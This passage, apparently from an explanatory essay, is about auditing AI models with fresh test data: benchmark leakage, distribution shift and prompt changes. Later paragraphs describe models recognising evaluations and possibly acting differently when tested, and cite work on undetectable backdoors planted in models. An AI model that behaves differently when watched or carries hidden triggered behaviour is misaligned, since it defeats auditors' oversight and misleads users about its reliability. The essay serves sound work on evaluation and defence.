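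Developers can expose a model to a test by accident, because public questions end up in the web pages and code they train on. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on a popular set of real software bugs. Every frontier model the company tested could reproduce details of at least some of the problems or their fixes.

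Slightly changing familiar questions gives some idea of the effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, although the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

If an auditor drew cases at random from a large public collection after the developer had committed, the bound would hold for that collection but not for new cases, because the developer could have trained on all of it. Choosing recent material doesn't solve this problem by itself, because a recent publication date doesn't establish that a test set is clean (*Uncheatable Eval*, 2026).

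For the insurer, the auditor could use claims that policyholders filed after the commitment appeared in a transparency log. Anyone who could check the filing dates could then confirm that the commitment came first. Someone would still have to determine the right decision in 10,000 cases, and customers would have to trust the auditor not to choose convenient cases.

Luck and colleagues see three ways to maintain a supply of independent data. Auditors can keep collecting new cases, audit continuously on users' own requests, or use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) instead explores certifying a measure of how well the model generalises to new data.

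### What a fresh test leaves open

Even a perfectly conducted audit covers only cases from the source D. If a fraction q of later cases come from elsewhere, the model could be wrong on all of them, so the overall error could be as high as (1 − q)·e + q, where e is the certified limit. For example, if the limit is 9% and a tenth of later claims involve a type of storm damage missing from the auditor's sample, the error could reach about 18%.

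The certificate also concerns average error, so a model with a true error of 9% could be wrong about every claim from one small town and right about nearly all the others. People who choose their own inputs, such as users trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, can look for the cases where the model fails.

For an agent, h includes the system prompt, so a new prompt voids the certificate. A company that edited its prompt every week, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025, would need a fresh test set every week or an argument that the edits couldn't affect the certified property.

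Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that all of them internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier reading their activations separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

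A model can detect a test only if the test differs from ordinary use. If the auditor's prompts came from the same source as customers' prompts, Hoeffding's bound would hold even for a model that tries to detect tests. That is a strong reason to draw test cases from real requests, with the users' permission, rather than write them for the audit. The enclave or server must also treat test requests exactly like any others, since a different system prompt or an unusual time of day could reveal the test.

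*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviour in some kinds of model that nobody can efficiently detect, including an auditor with complete access to the weights and training data. A fresh random test puts an upper limit on how often such behaviour affects ordinary cases, but it can't rule out behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input.
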